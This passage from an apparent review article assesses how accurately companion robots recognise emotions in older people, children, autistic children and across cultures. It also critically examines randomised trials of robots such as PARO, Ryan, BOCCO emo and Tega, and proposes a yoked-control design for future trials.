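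Measuring the software's accuracy in these groups is also hard. People with Parkinson's disease can usually say what they feel, so researchers could compare the software's output with their own accounts. For someone with advanced dementia, researchers would often have to ask a nurse or a relative. They would again be measuring how well the software agrees with an observer, though this observer would at least know the person.

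### Young children

Babies' faces match the textbook expressions of emotion poorly. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gently held down one-year-olds' arms to make them angry. Only 24% of the babies made the supposed anger face, while 54% made the surprise face and 25% the joy face (some made more than one). When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the fear face and 37% the joy face. The babies may not have felt what the researchers intended, but that would mean adults cannot easily tell what a baby feels even in a situation they set up themselves.

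Older children's faces are not much more reliable as a guide to what they feel. In a study that filmed families at home for four days, children scowled in only 16.2% of situations that the researchers classed as angry, such as squabbles with siblings. They raised their voices in 42% and whined in about 21%. Barrett and colleagues note that a parent can ignore a face more easily than a whine. A robot that watches the child's face is therefore using the least informative of these three signals.

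On posed photographs, software tends to misclassify older people's calm faces as distressed. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that their networks often made the opposite mistake with children, classifying sadness and anger as neutral, so a robot would tend to miss a child's distress. The networks also confused children's fear with surprise, and none of the remedies that helped with older faces reduced this. One possible reason is that children themselves mix up the two expressions, so their poses are alike.

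The best network scored an average of 0.78 for children and 0.84 for adults. But Gaya-Morey and colleagues put everyone under 18 into one group, and a 16-year-old can follow instructions to pose disgust far better than a three-year-old can. The children's score is therefore a poor guide to how well the network would perform on the preschoolers who play with Tega or Gabbo. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also mention an evaluation in which FaceReader, a commercial program, matched human judgements of artificially generated faces well for most age groups, but not for children.

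### Autistic children

Autistic children often show feelings in their own ways, so software trained on other children may misread them. In *Personalized Behaviour Models*, a survey of robots for autism therapy, Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2022) warn that a robot that learns from its estimates of an autistic child's feelings may end up with a "suboptimal behaviour model", meaning that it learns the wrong ways to behave towards the child.

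Shi and colleagues report the most detailed measurements. They recorded four autistic children at home over 19 sessions, for a little more than eight hours in all. Their software used the children's faces, body positions, voices and performance in the game. It ranked a moment of high arousal above one of low arousal 90% of the time, and made the equivalent ranking for valence correctly 83% of the time.

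These are respectable results for real homes, but they do not mean that the software was right nine times out of ten, because ranking two moments is easier than judging one. The software was also scored against labels from annotators rather than from the children, and the annotators agreed with each other on only 83% of the arousal labels and 81% of the valence labels. Four children are too few to represent a condition that varies so much from child to child. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which software estimating autistic children's engagement reached an average agreement of only 60% with human experts.

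### Voices and language models

A talking toy or a robot such as ElliQ depends more on speech than on faces, which can lead to different errors. For example, Gabbo failed to hear "I'm sad", and Ryan tended to interrupt slow speakers. These cases show how such errors happen but not how often, because calculating a rate also requires counting the times the robot heard correctly.

The live speech models that Bartelds and colleagues tested could mostly tell a synthetic crying voice from a calm one. Recognizing that a hoarse 88-year-old feels slightly low, or that a lisping four-year-old is close to a tantrum, would be much harder.

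Models that interpret images and sound together with language may take the situation into account better than older classifiers do. If a woman frowns at a crossword, such a model could suggest that she is thinking, whereas Ryan's network can only assign one of three labels. But these models' knowledge of faces comes largely from what people have written about them, and writers share the annotators' assumptions. A description such as "she looks wistful" is also harder to mark right or wrong than a score of −0.37, so a maker that moves to a language model needs to test it more carefully.

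### Culture

Cowen and colleagues trained one model on American faces and another on Japanese faces, and each did worse on faces from the other country. Much of the problem was that the Japanese participants expressed many emotions, including joy and disgust, with smaller movements. When the researchers rescaled the expressions to the usual range in each country, the predictions improved sharply. Without that correction, a robot trained on American faces would probably underestimate a Japanese owner's pleasure.

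Rescaling cannot fix every difference. English and Japanese speakers gave similar reports of many specific emotions after watching the same clips. Their valence ratings were also fairly similar (correlation 0.74), but their arousal ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). A robot that adjusts its behaviour to arousal would therefore need local evidence about what people find exciting or calming. The Japanese sample was small, so the exact figures may change.

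Other research suggests caution in applying one set of facial expressions across cultures. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* asked Japanese adults to show how they would look in various emotional scenarios, and only their expressions of happiness and surprise were clear. Scientific American reports that Westerners and East Asians have similar ideas of how a face shows pain, but different ideas of how it shows pleasure.

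### What 80% and 90% would mean

Abdollahi and colleagues adjusted Ryan's network on pictures of people over 50 until its accuracy "on the training data" settled at around 80%. The network had already seen those pictures and their labels, so this figure does not measure how often Ryan is right about new pictures. Its accuracy on those may be much lower.

Accuracy scores depend on the test pictures as much as on the software, so even a sound result on new pictures may not carry over to a different set. One design that Wang tested had scored 92.5% on RAF-DB's own test photographs. On FACES, the same version scored 77.7% with young adults and 62.6% with older ones. A version trained on AffectNet improved on a different set, from 67.9% on AffectNet's varied internet pictures to 92.0% on young adults posing in a studio.

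To support a claim of 90%, a maker would have to publish several things:

- the ages, health and countries of the people in the test, none of whom should appear in the training data
- how the testers decided what each person felt: by asking the person, by asking observers, or by telling an actor what to pose
- how common each feeling was, how often the robot missed it and how often the robot reported it wrongly
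- how often the robot lost the face or misheard the words, and whether those failures counted as errors
- whether the robot's own camera and microphone recorded the test, in the kind of room where people will use it

In a test of how well a robot reads emotions, the number of people matters more than the number of pictures. Ryan's camera takes 36,000 frames an hour, but an hour with one resident only shows how well the robot reads that resident. If a maker tested 100 people once each and the robot read 90 of them correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. That would be precise enough for one overall figure, but a maker that claims its robot recognises 20 emotions would need about 100 people for each emotion to be equally sure of each, or some 2,000 readings from different people.

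Test results also depend on how researchers divide the recordings. Shi and colleagues point out that some earlier studies trained and tested their software on moments from the same session. A child's face often changes little from one second to the next, so the software could score well by matching test images to nearly identical ones from its training. Shi and colleagues trained their software on earlier sessions and tested it on later ones, which is how a robot in a home would have to work.

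A maker should also say whether the robot's confidence matches its accuracy. Three of Wang's models were less accurate and more overconfident on older faces than on young ones. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew from 10–20 points on young faces to 18–33 on older ones. A robot could avoid many errors by doing nothing when its confidence is low, but only if it makes more mistakes when its confidence is low.

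### More signals, or one familiar person

Analyzing voices as well as faces should help, at least with children. In the family recordings, a robot that detected only scowls would have identified 16% of the angry situations. One that also detected raised voices and whining would have identified at least 42%, and up to 79% if the three signs never overlapped. But it would also have raised more false alarms, because children also shout in games and whine when they are tired.

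Adding other signals, such as speech, to facial expression helps most when the signals fail for different reasons. Wrinkles can mislead a camera but don't affect a microphone, so if a robot misreads an older woman's resting face, her cheerful words can help correct the error. Her words don't help when she is hiding sadness, because she will control them as well as her expression. Parkinson's disease may make both the face and the voice less expressive, so both signals can fail at once.

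Much of the error comes from differences between people, so software might do better by learning one person's habits. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving a child's own earlier sessions extra weight alongside the other children's data. This improved the ranking scores by only 2 points for arousal and 3 for valence over software that treated all the children alike, though the gains were consistent across the four children. Training on one child's data alone did worse than either method because there was too little of it.

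For older people, a robot could record each user's resting face and look only for changes from it, which ought to remove many of the false "sad" readings. One of Wang's side experiments suggests this would not remove the whole age gap. Wang built a simple classifier that ignored skin and wrinkles and measured only how far points on the face had moved from the same person's neutral photograph. It still scored lower on older people (78.8%) than on young ones (87.1%). Older people may differ more from one another in how they pose some emotions, and a resting baseline would not capture those differences.

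To learn those differences, a robot needs someone to tell it when it is right. A user like Anthony Niemiec could do this, but a three-year-old or a woman with advanced dementia often cannot. A parent or nurse would have to correct the robot instead, and it would learn their interpretation of what the person feels.

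## Whether responding to feelings helps older people

Supporters of emotion-aware robots need to show both that companion robots help older people and that they help more when they adapt to how a person feels. A trial that compares a robot with no robot can test only the first claim. Much of the best evidence comes from such trials, often with robots that cannot recognise feelings.

### A robot seal and the same seal switched off

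The largest trial of PARO, the robot seal, compared it with an identical seal whose robotics were disabled. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) enrolled 415 people with dementia from 28 care homes around Brisbane, Australia. They randomly assigned nine homes to PARO, ten to the disabled seal (the "plush toy") and nine to usual care. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, an assistant handed each resident in the seal groups a seal, read out a short introduction and let them do as they liked with it for 15 minutes. In earlier trials a person had led the sessions, so the benefit might have come from that person.

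The researchers filmed residents before and during some sessions, and coders measured how long each resident showed particular feelings and behaviours. After ten weeks, residents talked more to the working PARO than to the disabled one, and looked at it much more. But the coders found no reliable difference between the two seals in residents' pleasure, sadness, anxiety, anger or agitation.

The working seal did give more pleasure at first. This table shows how much the pleasure score rose from the 15 minutes before a session to the 15 minutes during it:

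| Week | PARO | Plush toy | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.2 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| 5 | +4.6 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| 10 | +2.7 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

PARO's lead over the plush toy shrank from 5.5 points in the first week to 1.2 in the tenth, when it could easily have been due to chance. A two-week trial would have measured PARO only while its lead was largest.

At ten weeks, residents showed more pleasure with PARO than with usual care, while the plush toy had no such advantage. This doesn't establish that the robotics helped, because the direct comparison between the two seals was inconclusive. On video, PARO reduced agitation slightly more than usual care did, but not reliably more than the plush toy. Care staff also rated each resident's agitation over the previous fortnight, and their ratings showed no difference between any of the groups, though many staff left the forms incomplete.

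Residents with PARO also showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks 1 and 5. In the videos, some resented the interruption, some were upset when the assistant took the seal away, and others were angry when fellow residents kept handling it. They were not angry at the seal itself. An assistant who noticed the irritation could have come back later, and a robot that recognised it could in principle do the same.

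Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be an adequate substitute for PARO when money is short. PARO costs about £5,000, according to *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*. Moyle's study shows that a robot can hold people's attention without improving their mood much more than a toy does, which is a reason to be careful with studies that treat engagement as a benefit. Because PARO cannot respond to sadness, the study leaves open whether emotion recognition would help.

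In a newer trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, researchers assigned six Japanese facilities to one or three sessions a week with the seal for a month, and assessed 85 residents. Carers' burden fell significantly in the group with three sessions. Residents' symptoms improved too, but by an amount that chance could explain (p = 0.068). Carers usually rate both the residents' symptoms and their own burden on the questionnaire the researchers used, and a carer who gets a quiet 15 minutes may feel less burdened even if the resident's symptoms have not changed.

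### What the pooled trials show

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, gathered 34 reports of randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including older people, children and other patients. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between groups in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one. These are the outcomes that matter most for older people, with positive numbers favouring the robots:

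| Outcome | Trials | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | Likely range in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 |

Only the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety, delusions and apathy in dementia, was statistically significant. When Kim and Jeon recalculated it without each of the six trials in turn, it lost significance in five cases. The last column of the table estimates the range in which the true effect would fall in a care home outside the trials, which makes it more useful to a manager than the averages. Every range includes zero, so a robot that works on average might bring no benefit in a particular home.

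An earlier pooled analysis by Ong and colleagues appears more favourable. According to *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, it covered 14 studies with 1,256 people and found that robots reduced agitation and improved positive mood and social interaction, but did not improve depression, anxiety or quality of life. Its estimate for agitation was 0.38, close to Kim and Jeon's 0.32, so the two analyses differ mainly in how certain their estimates are. Kim and Jeon used a method that gives wider margins of error when there are few trials, which seems right because they had only four.

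Neither average shows whether PARO's responses add any benefit beyond that of the disabled seal. For agitation, Kim and Jeon used the Brisbane trial's comparison of PARO with usual care, not its comparison of PARO with the disabled seal, so their average could include any benefit of holding something soft.

The largest single effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms, 1.05, came from a four-month care-home trial of Joy for All cats and dogs, which are among the simplest robots. They purr or bark, respond to touch, and cost much less than PARO. The result shows that a large measured benefit does not require emotion recognition. It does not prove that cheaper robots work better, because the trial ran partly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when residents probably had fewer visitors, and its homes and measures differed from those in the PARO trials.

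### Pets and conversation at home

Most of these trials took place in institutions, whereas ElliQ and similar robots are meant for people living at home. Psychiatric News Alert's *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) reports a trial by Steven Albert and colleagues with 50 pairs of older people and their caregivers. Half of the older people chose a robotic cat, dog, kitten or puppy, and the rest waited four weeks for theirs. Average positive-emotion scores rose from 40.7 to 45.9 with a pet and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 without one. Negative emotions fell slightly in both groups, with no difference between them.

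The pet group gained 7.3 points relative to the other group, but it had started 3 points lower, so it finished only 4.3 points ahead. Some of its rise could have been a return to its usual level, which happens in any group that starts low by chance.

Caregivers supplied the scores and knew who had received a pet, so they may have rated those people as happier because they expected them to be. The researchers also noticed that people who did not play with their pets still showed them to others and talked about them. They therefore describe the pet as "an environmental stimulus as much as an interaction partner". They suggest comparing it with a simple stuffed animal next, as the Brisbane researchers did.

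Murayama and Takase, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, tested a small talking robot called BOCCO emo with lonely people in Japan aged 65 or over who lived alone. They randomly assigned 73 people to four weeks with the robot or with no robot, and analysed the 68 who finished. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, the average score fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it, a difference of 3.1 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Well-being also improved, but depression and contact with other people did not reliably change.

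In these conversations, BOCCO emo sent each voice message to trained human operators, who worked in shifts around the clock and wrote an empathetic reply for it to speak. The robot also delivered automatic greetings, quizzes and reminders, and relatives could send messages through it. One 90-year-old woman found the conversations "similar to interpersonal communication", as might be expected when a person writes the replies.

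The operators could presumably understand a widow's remark about her husband far better than software trained on film reviews, so the trial shows roughly what happens when emotion recognition is as good as a person's. Even then, the benefit was less than half the 7 points the researchers had planned for as a meaningful difference. They think the findings probably apply to other social robots, including automatic ones. That seems optimistic, because some participants said human-written replies made the conversations feel authentic.

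The trial also had no group whose robot gave friendly but generic answers, so its results cannot show how much the tailored replies contributed. SECOM, which provided the service with a partner, funded the work. Its staff handed out the questionnaires when they set up and collected the robots. Participants filled these in by themselves, but some may still have wanted to please the staff.

Reviews of other trials on loneliness reach different conclusions, largely because they admit different studies:

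- *Wired for companionship* found a reduction of 0.59 standard deviations across 19 studies, but only eight of them had a control group.
- *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* measured change from before to after and found a reduction of 0.48 with robots and 0.27 with agents that had no robot body. The uncertainty around the robot figure was wide enough to include the other.
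- *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 people. The average reduction was 0.67, but the confidence interval ran from a huge reduction to a huge increase.

Before-and-after figures include changes that would have happened anyway. In the Japanese trial, people without a robot improved about a sixth as much as those with one. Still, the averages all suggest less loneliness, and it is reasonable to think a robot often helps a little compared with nothing.

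Fewer studies compare robots with other kinds of company. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* describes a trial in which the robot dog AIBO reduced loneliness about as much as visits from a real dog. One trial is not enough to conclude that a real dog's ability to respond to people's moods adds no benefit.

### A robot that adapts to culture

The CARESSES project compared two versions of the same robot, Pepper, that differed in cultural knowledge rather than emotion recognition. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested them in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. The adapted version chose greetings and topics to suit whether a resident identified as English, Indian or Japanese. The other version chose them without that information, so it might have bowed to an English resident and asked about sumo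 wrestling. Both versions learned residents' individual preferences over time, and residents did not know which version they had.

Each robot spent up to 18 hours with a resident over two weeks. The researchers measured emotional wellbeing from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and loneliness from 8 to 32, where lower is better:

| Group | Residents | Wellbeing before | Wellbeing after | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
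|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Pepper | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| Less adapted Pepper | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 | 15.7 | 16.5 |

Wellbeing was significantly better with the adapted robot than with usual care. But scores rose six points with the robot and fell 15 points in usual care, so the fall accounted for about 70% of the gap. The spread of scores in usual care more than doubled over the fortnight, so a few very unhappy residents probably caused most of the fall. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some may have been disappointed at seeing neighbours receive a robot, which would make the robot's benefit look larger than it was.

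Differences in loneliness were not significant, and the less adapted robot's group had the larger drop.

The evidence that cultural adaptation itself helped is weak. The strongest evidence is that emotional problems came to limit residents' daily activities more in the less adapted robot's group, but not in the adapted robot's group (p = 0.066). With so many outcomes measured, one result this close to significance would be expected by chance. The paper's text also reports a near-significant advantage in overall mental health for the adapted robot over the less adapted one, but its table gives the same figures for the adapted robot compared with usual care.

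Residents barely noticed the adaptation. They rated their robot's cultural competence at an average of 22.4 out of 28 with the adapted version and 21.3 with the other. Emotional adaptation could also go largely unnoticed if an ordinary friendly robot already seems attentive enough.

### Ten residents and two versions of Ryan

The Ryan trial comes closer to testing emotional adaptation. Abdollahi and colleagues recruited ten residents of a senior housing complex in Colorado, aged 65 to 93. All had diagnosed or suspected early dementia and signs of depression. Each had six sessions of about 15 minutes with Ryan over three weeks. Five began with the emotion-aware version and five with a plain version that had a fixed script and a blank face. Each group switched versions after three sessions. This crossover design lets researchers compare each person with themselves, which is useful because some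 people are far more talkative than others.

Residents used an average of 4.11 words per reply with the emotion-aware version and 3.71 with the plain one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). But the emotion-aware version made no significant difference to residents' expressions, as measured by Ryan's software (p = 0.45), or to how positive their words were (p = 0.96). Their mood improved with both versions. On a scale of drawn faces from 0 to 10, the median rose from 7 before a session to 9 after it.

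The rise in mood was large, but it is no evidence for emotional adaptation, since sessions with the plain robot contributed to it too. Nor is it strong evidence for robots, because no resident spent a session with a person instead, such as looking at photographs with a student. Fifteen minutes of anyone's attention might have had the same effect.

The remaining measure, word count, differed by 0.4 words per reply, or two extra words in every five replies. The emotion-aware script may have produced these directly, because it answered neutral responses with open questions, which invite longer answers whether or not the robot has identified the person's emotion correctly. Longer answers also don't always mean that people are happier, since people also talk at length when they complain or repeat themselves to a robot that has misheard them.

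The statistics make the difference look more certain than it is. The published test implies more than 12,000 records from about 15 hours of conversation, or one every four seconds or so. That is very fast for questions and answers, so the software may have logged some replies more than once. The records also came from only ten people, so they can show precisely how those ten behaved but are much weaker evidence of how other people would.

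The lack of a difference in facial expressions is also hard to interpret. In the first group's sessions with the plain robot, Ryan's software labelled 51% of expressions negative, even though residents generally reported a better mood afterwards. If the software mistook resting or thoughtful faces for unhappy ones, as similar software does, it could have missed a real improvement. It would also have given the emotion-aware Ryan wrong information, so the trial would have tested emotional adaptation with poor recognition.

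Even a convincing difference between the two versions would not show that recognising feelings helped. Abdollahi and colleagues write that the versions differed only in empathy, which here covers two changes. One robot recognised feelings and used them to choose its replies, and it also had a moving face. The other had neither feature. Any benefit might have come from the moving face, even if the robot had smiled at random.

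The residents' comments suggest that Ryan's face mattered a great deal. Several mentioned the smile without being asked specifically about it. "When she wasn't smiling she was kind of crummy," one said, and another wanted the smiles to last longer. Their caregiver also said they kept bringing up the smile. None of the published comments praises Ryan for noticing how the speaker felt, although residents agreed in a survey that the robot empathised with them.

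Depression scores on a 30-point questionnaire improved for seven of the ten participants, but everyone had used both versions of the robot by then, so the improvement cannot be attributed to either version. One woman's score fell by 16 points, while the whole group's combined score fell by a net 19.

Most of the authors held positions at the company that makes Ryan, which received the public grant that funded the study. To their credit, they published the unfavourable results alongside the favourable one. But they also wrote the dialogue, chose the measures and built the software that did much of the measuring, so a replication by an independent team would be very valuable.

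### Friendlier faces and livelier robots

Other experiments show how much a robot's facial expressions can affect people even when the robot doesn't recognize their emotions. In *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior*, Yueh, Lin and Lin had 53 people in Taiwan, aged 65 to 85, play a game with two humanoid robots in which the players call on one another. One robot looked happy and the other unhappy, regardless of how the person felt. The robots also differed in how often they called on the person, about 75% of the time for one and 25% for the other.

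People accepted a robot more, felt more rapport with it and trusted it more when it had a happy face. The effect on rapport and trust was much larger when the robot tended to leave them out of the game, so the happy face partly offset the exclusion. People also called on the excluding robot more often than the inclusive one, apparently out of fairness. If a fixed smile can have these effects in one game, Ryan's blank-faced version was at a disadvantage because of its face alone.

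A warm manner may not make people want to use a robot, however. Besser, Zeigler-Hill and Mazuz (2026), in *Reflecting the Self*, randomly assigned 527 older adults to watch a video of a robot behaving either empathically or coldly. Those who saw the empathic robot found it more likable and felt more acknowledged by it, but they did not find it safer or more intelligent and were no keener to use one. People who scored high on narcissistic rivalry, a tendency to be defensive and antagonistic, felt less acknowledged by the empathic robot, which suggests that some people dislike an empathic style even when the robot performs it well. Because the participants only watched a video, the study tested the robot's style of behaviour and not its ability to respond to their feelings.

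Two registered trials test whether it helps for LOVOT, the warm robot on wheels, to be lively. Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being* has 60 participants. Some get a mute robot that reacts only when someone triggers it, with a purr or a blink, while others get one that moves around, follows people and responds to sounds. The registry entry gave December 2025 as the completion date. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life* (2025) compares a quiet LOVOT, an active one and no robot in long-term care, five days a week for a month, with weekly questions about wellbeing. Neither entry reports results.

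These trials should improve on comparisons with no robot, because everyone in the quiet group still gets a warm, expensive and novel object. But if the active LOVOT does better, that will be evidence that movement, sound and taking the initiative help. It won't show that responding to feelings helps, because a robot can roll up to someone's chair without detecting whether she is sad.

### The same robot with someone else's feelings

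A decisive trial would use what psychologists call a yoked control. The robot's face, voice, stories and activity would be the same for everyone, and only whose feelings it responds to would differ. Suppose Ruth and Joan have identical robots. Ruth's receives emotion scores from her own face and voice. Joan's responds to her words and keeps to the subject, but its emotion scores were recorded from another resident. It smiles and consoles as often as a normal robot would, but at moments unrelated to how she feels.

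If people like Ruth fared better than people like Joan, liveliness could not be the reason. But the cause might be that well-timed sympathy helped Ruth, or that badly timed sympathy upset Joan. To separate these, the trial needs another group whose robot has the same expressive face and a pleasant manner but uses no emotion scores at all. The possible results would then mean different things:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
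|---|---|
| Own feelings best, no scores next, borrowed feelings worst | Well-timed responses help and badly timed ones harm |
| Own and borrowed feelings equal, both better than no scores | Emotional displays help, but recognition does not |
| Own feelings and no scores equal, both better than borrowed feelings | Mistimed responses harm, and recognition adds nothing to a pleasant manner |
| No difference between the groups | Any effect of emotional adaptation is too small to detect |

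Ryan would suit such a trial because it stores emotion scores separately from the words it recognises. A robot built on a language model is harder to test, because the model would still pick up feelings from the user's words even if researchers swapped the labels for face and tone of voice. The trial would then show only what the face and voice add. Some makers might find that more useful, since they could judge whether the camera is worth having.

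Borrowed scores will often be right by accident. If residents are neutral 80% of the time, pleased 10% and unhappy 10%, scores from another resident will match anyway in:

0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of moments

So even with perfect recognition, Ruth's and Joan's robots would be responding to different feelings only about a third of the time. Imperfect recognition would make the difference between them smaller still. Researchers could increase it by holding sessions when feelings are stronger, such as after a family visit or in the late afternoon, when people with dementia often become agitated.

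The effect could therefore be modest, and the trial would have to be large. In the Japanese study, the standard deviation of the change in loneliness was about 5.6 points. Suppose emotional adaptation adds half of the 3.1-point benefit found there, or 1.55 points. For an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5.6² / 1.55² ≈ 205 people

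A trial with three groups would need 615 people, about 50% more than the Brisbane trial. That is expensive, but New York State alone has bought more than 615 ElliQ robots, so there is money for robots. A crossover trial would need fewer people, but it suits feelings that change within a session better than loneliness, which may carry over from one version of the robot to the next.

Nearly every trial described here was weakened because people and their carers knew whether they had a robot. Using identical robots would also solve this problem, because residents, relatives, nurses and the researchers who rate the results could all be unaware of whose feelings a robot was responding to. Residents in the same home could have different versions, so the trial would need fewer participants than if whole homes were assigned to one version.

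The trial's main outcome should be loneliness, depression or distress. Residents who can answer questions could rate themselves, and independent coders could rate the others from videos. The robot's own emotion scores would be unsuitable, because software that misclassifies a resting face as sad would make the same error when measuring the outcome. The trial should also last long enough for the novelty to fade. PARO gave more pleasure than the plush toy at first, but this advantage had largely disappeared by the fifth week, so three months is a sensible minimum.

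During the trial, researchers should sometimes stop the conversation to ask residents how they feel, then compare the answers with the scores. Without this check, a disappointing result could mean either that the robot failed to recognise feelings or that recognising them made no difference. Better software could fix the first problem, but it would not help if residents did not need a robot to respond to their feelings.

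A robot that responds to someone else's feelings could do harm, for instance by smiling while Joan talked about a death. Participants would have to know in advance that their robot might respond to another person's signals, and in an emergency it would have to respond to their own. Researchers should also agree beforehand on when to switch a distressed resident to a normal robot. They would still analyse her results with her original group, because excluding the people most upset by mistimed responses would hide the harm they were trying to measure.

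## Whether responding to feelings helps children

Researchers have tested emotional adaptation more often with children than with older people, mostly with robot tutors. Tutoring suits experiments because a vocabulary test gives a clear result after a few weeks, and a child cannot raise her score just to please the researchers. Several teams also gave both groups of children a robot and varied how it behaved, which avoids the main weakness of trials that compare a robot with no robot. So far, adaptive robots have changed children's behaviour more clearly than their learning, and the best evidence of extra learning comes from a robot that did much more than read faces.

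### Happier faces

Gordon and colleagues analysed data from 18 of the 34 preschool children who enrolled in the first Tega experiment. They left out seven who had completed fewer than three sessions, and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the robot's spoken directions. Nine of the remaining children played with a Tega that learned from their faces, and nine with one that did not. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose 7 points with the learning robot and fell 18 points with the other, on a scale from −100 to 100 (p = 0.025).

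Most of that 25-point gap comes from the fall. The rise of 7 points had a standard error of 6, so it could easily be due to chance. The learning robot may mainly have kept children from tiring of it, rather than made them happier. The groups differed significantly in how much their valence changed, but not in their valence in the first or last session.

Gordon and colleagues used the same software to steer the robot and to score the result. They trained Tega to earn a reward that included valence, then compared the two robots on valence. A robot can do well on such a test by finding behaviour that makes the software register smiles, whether or not the children are enjoying themselves. If the software misread a child's expression as happiness, the robot would have learned to prompt more of that expression, and the results would have included the same error. A teacher's ratings of the children's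 moods would have been a useful check.

The experiment also did not test whether responding to feelings is better than ignoring them, because both versions of Tega read children's faces and responded. One adapted its rules to each child, and the other kept its starting rules, which mostly had it mirror the child's mood. A cheerful Tega that ignored children's faces might have done as well as either. Mirroring may even be a poor strategy, since children's valence dropped sharply in the ten seconds after Tega acted sad.

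The experiment shows very little about whether responding to feelings helps unhappy children, because Tega never detected a lasting negative state. The team also did not compare how much Spanish the two groups learned. Children did learn some words, especially "blue", "monkey" and "clean", which were among the words the game repeated most.

### More words from better-chosen stories

The 2019 Tega study compared learning across three groups of children. Park and colleagues worked with 67 bilingual children and English learners, aged four to six, at three schools in the Boston area. One group heard stories that a robot chose to suit each child, another heard stories from a robot with a fixed curriculum, and a third had no robot. The robots visited for three months, and each child had six to eight weekly sessions. The researchers put 25 rare words into four of the storybooks, for example by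 replacing "noise" with "clamor". Afterwards they asked the children to match each word to one of four pictures.

A child who knows none of the words and guesses will get about 75% wrong. If children guess whenever they don't know a word, an error rate can be turned into a number of words known:

words known = 25 × (1 − error rate / 0.75)

| Group | Children who finished | Error rate before | Error rate after | Words known after |
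|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised robot | 22 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 8 |
| Fixed curriculum | 20 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 5 |
| No robot | 23 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0 |

The personalised robot's lead of about three words was 0.69 standard deviations (p = 0.028), a good result for a few short sessions. Park and colleagues took the four books from an earlier study by Collins, in which a person read to young English learners. Those children made 0.53 errors per word when the reader explained the words and 0.68 when the reader did not. The personalised robot therefore did about as well as a person who explained the words, though the comparison is rough because Collins's children heard eight stories three times each in three weeks.

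It is unclear how much of the three-word lead came from reading emotion. Both robots used the children's names and were equally expressive, differing only in which stories they told. But the personalised robot chose its stories based on the child's words and grammar as well as facial activity. Matching a story's difficulty to a child's English could easily produce a gain of this size on its own. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group whose robot used the children's answers and retellings but not their facial activity.

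Park and colleagues defend using facial expressions by pointing out that children who tried to answer a question had usually shown livelier faces while listening to the relevant part of the story. The link was weak, with an effect size of 0.095 across both robot groups and 0.24 in the personalised group. Even a strong link would not justify using them, because the robot can detect whether a child answers by waiting.

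Children with the personalised robot also leaned forward more, and wrist sensors recorded more signs of arousal. But the difference in arousal also appeared during the opening greeting, when the two robots behaved alike. The children may have been looking forward to stories they had enjoyed in earlier weeks, or the groups may have differed from the start.

Personalisation can help children learn even when the robot does not estimate their feelings. In *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study*, Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) placed a NAO humanoid robot in each of two British classrooms for two weeks. The 59 pupils were seven or eight years old. One robot used the children's names, spoke informally, adjusted its movements to the child's behaviour and matched its performance in the sorting game to theirs. The other did none of this. Pupils with the personalised robot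 learned more about the Stone Age, which was new to them. Each version of the robot worked in only one class, so a difference between the classes or their teachers could have contributed. Still, the result makes it more plausible that Tega's success came more from well-chosen stories than from the camera.

### Pupils who notice empathy but don't learn more

EMOTE, a European research project, built robot tutors designed to be empathic and compared them with versions that lacked the empathic features. *Endowing a Robotic Tutor with Empathic Qualities* (Obaid, Aylett and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's pilot study, in which 26 pupils aged 10 and 11 practised map reading with one version or the other. Pupils rated the empathic robot as more empathic, but the researchers found no other significant difference, including in learning. With 13 pupils in each group, the pilot had an 80%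 chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.1 standard deviations, so it could have missed a useful benefit.

*Empathic Robot for Group Learning* (Alves-Oliveira, Sequeira and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger experiment with 63 pupils at a school in Portugal. Their average age was nearly 14, much older than the children in the Tega study. The pupils played a game about building a sustainable city, either in pairs with a robot or in threes without one. The empathic robot estimated the group's mood from facial expressions and from whether the pupils were looking at the game. If they seemed bored and were slow to decide, it might ask, "what should we do now?" If they seemed engaged, it might tell them they were playing well.

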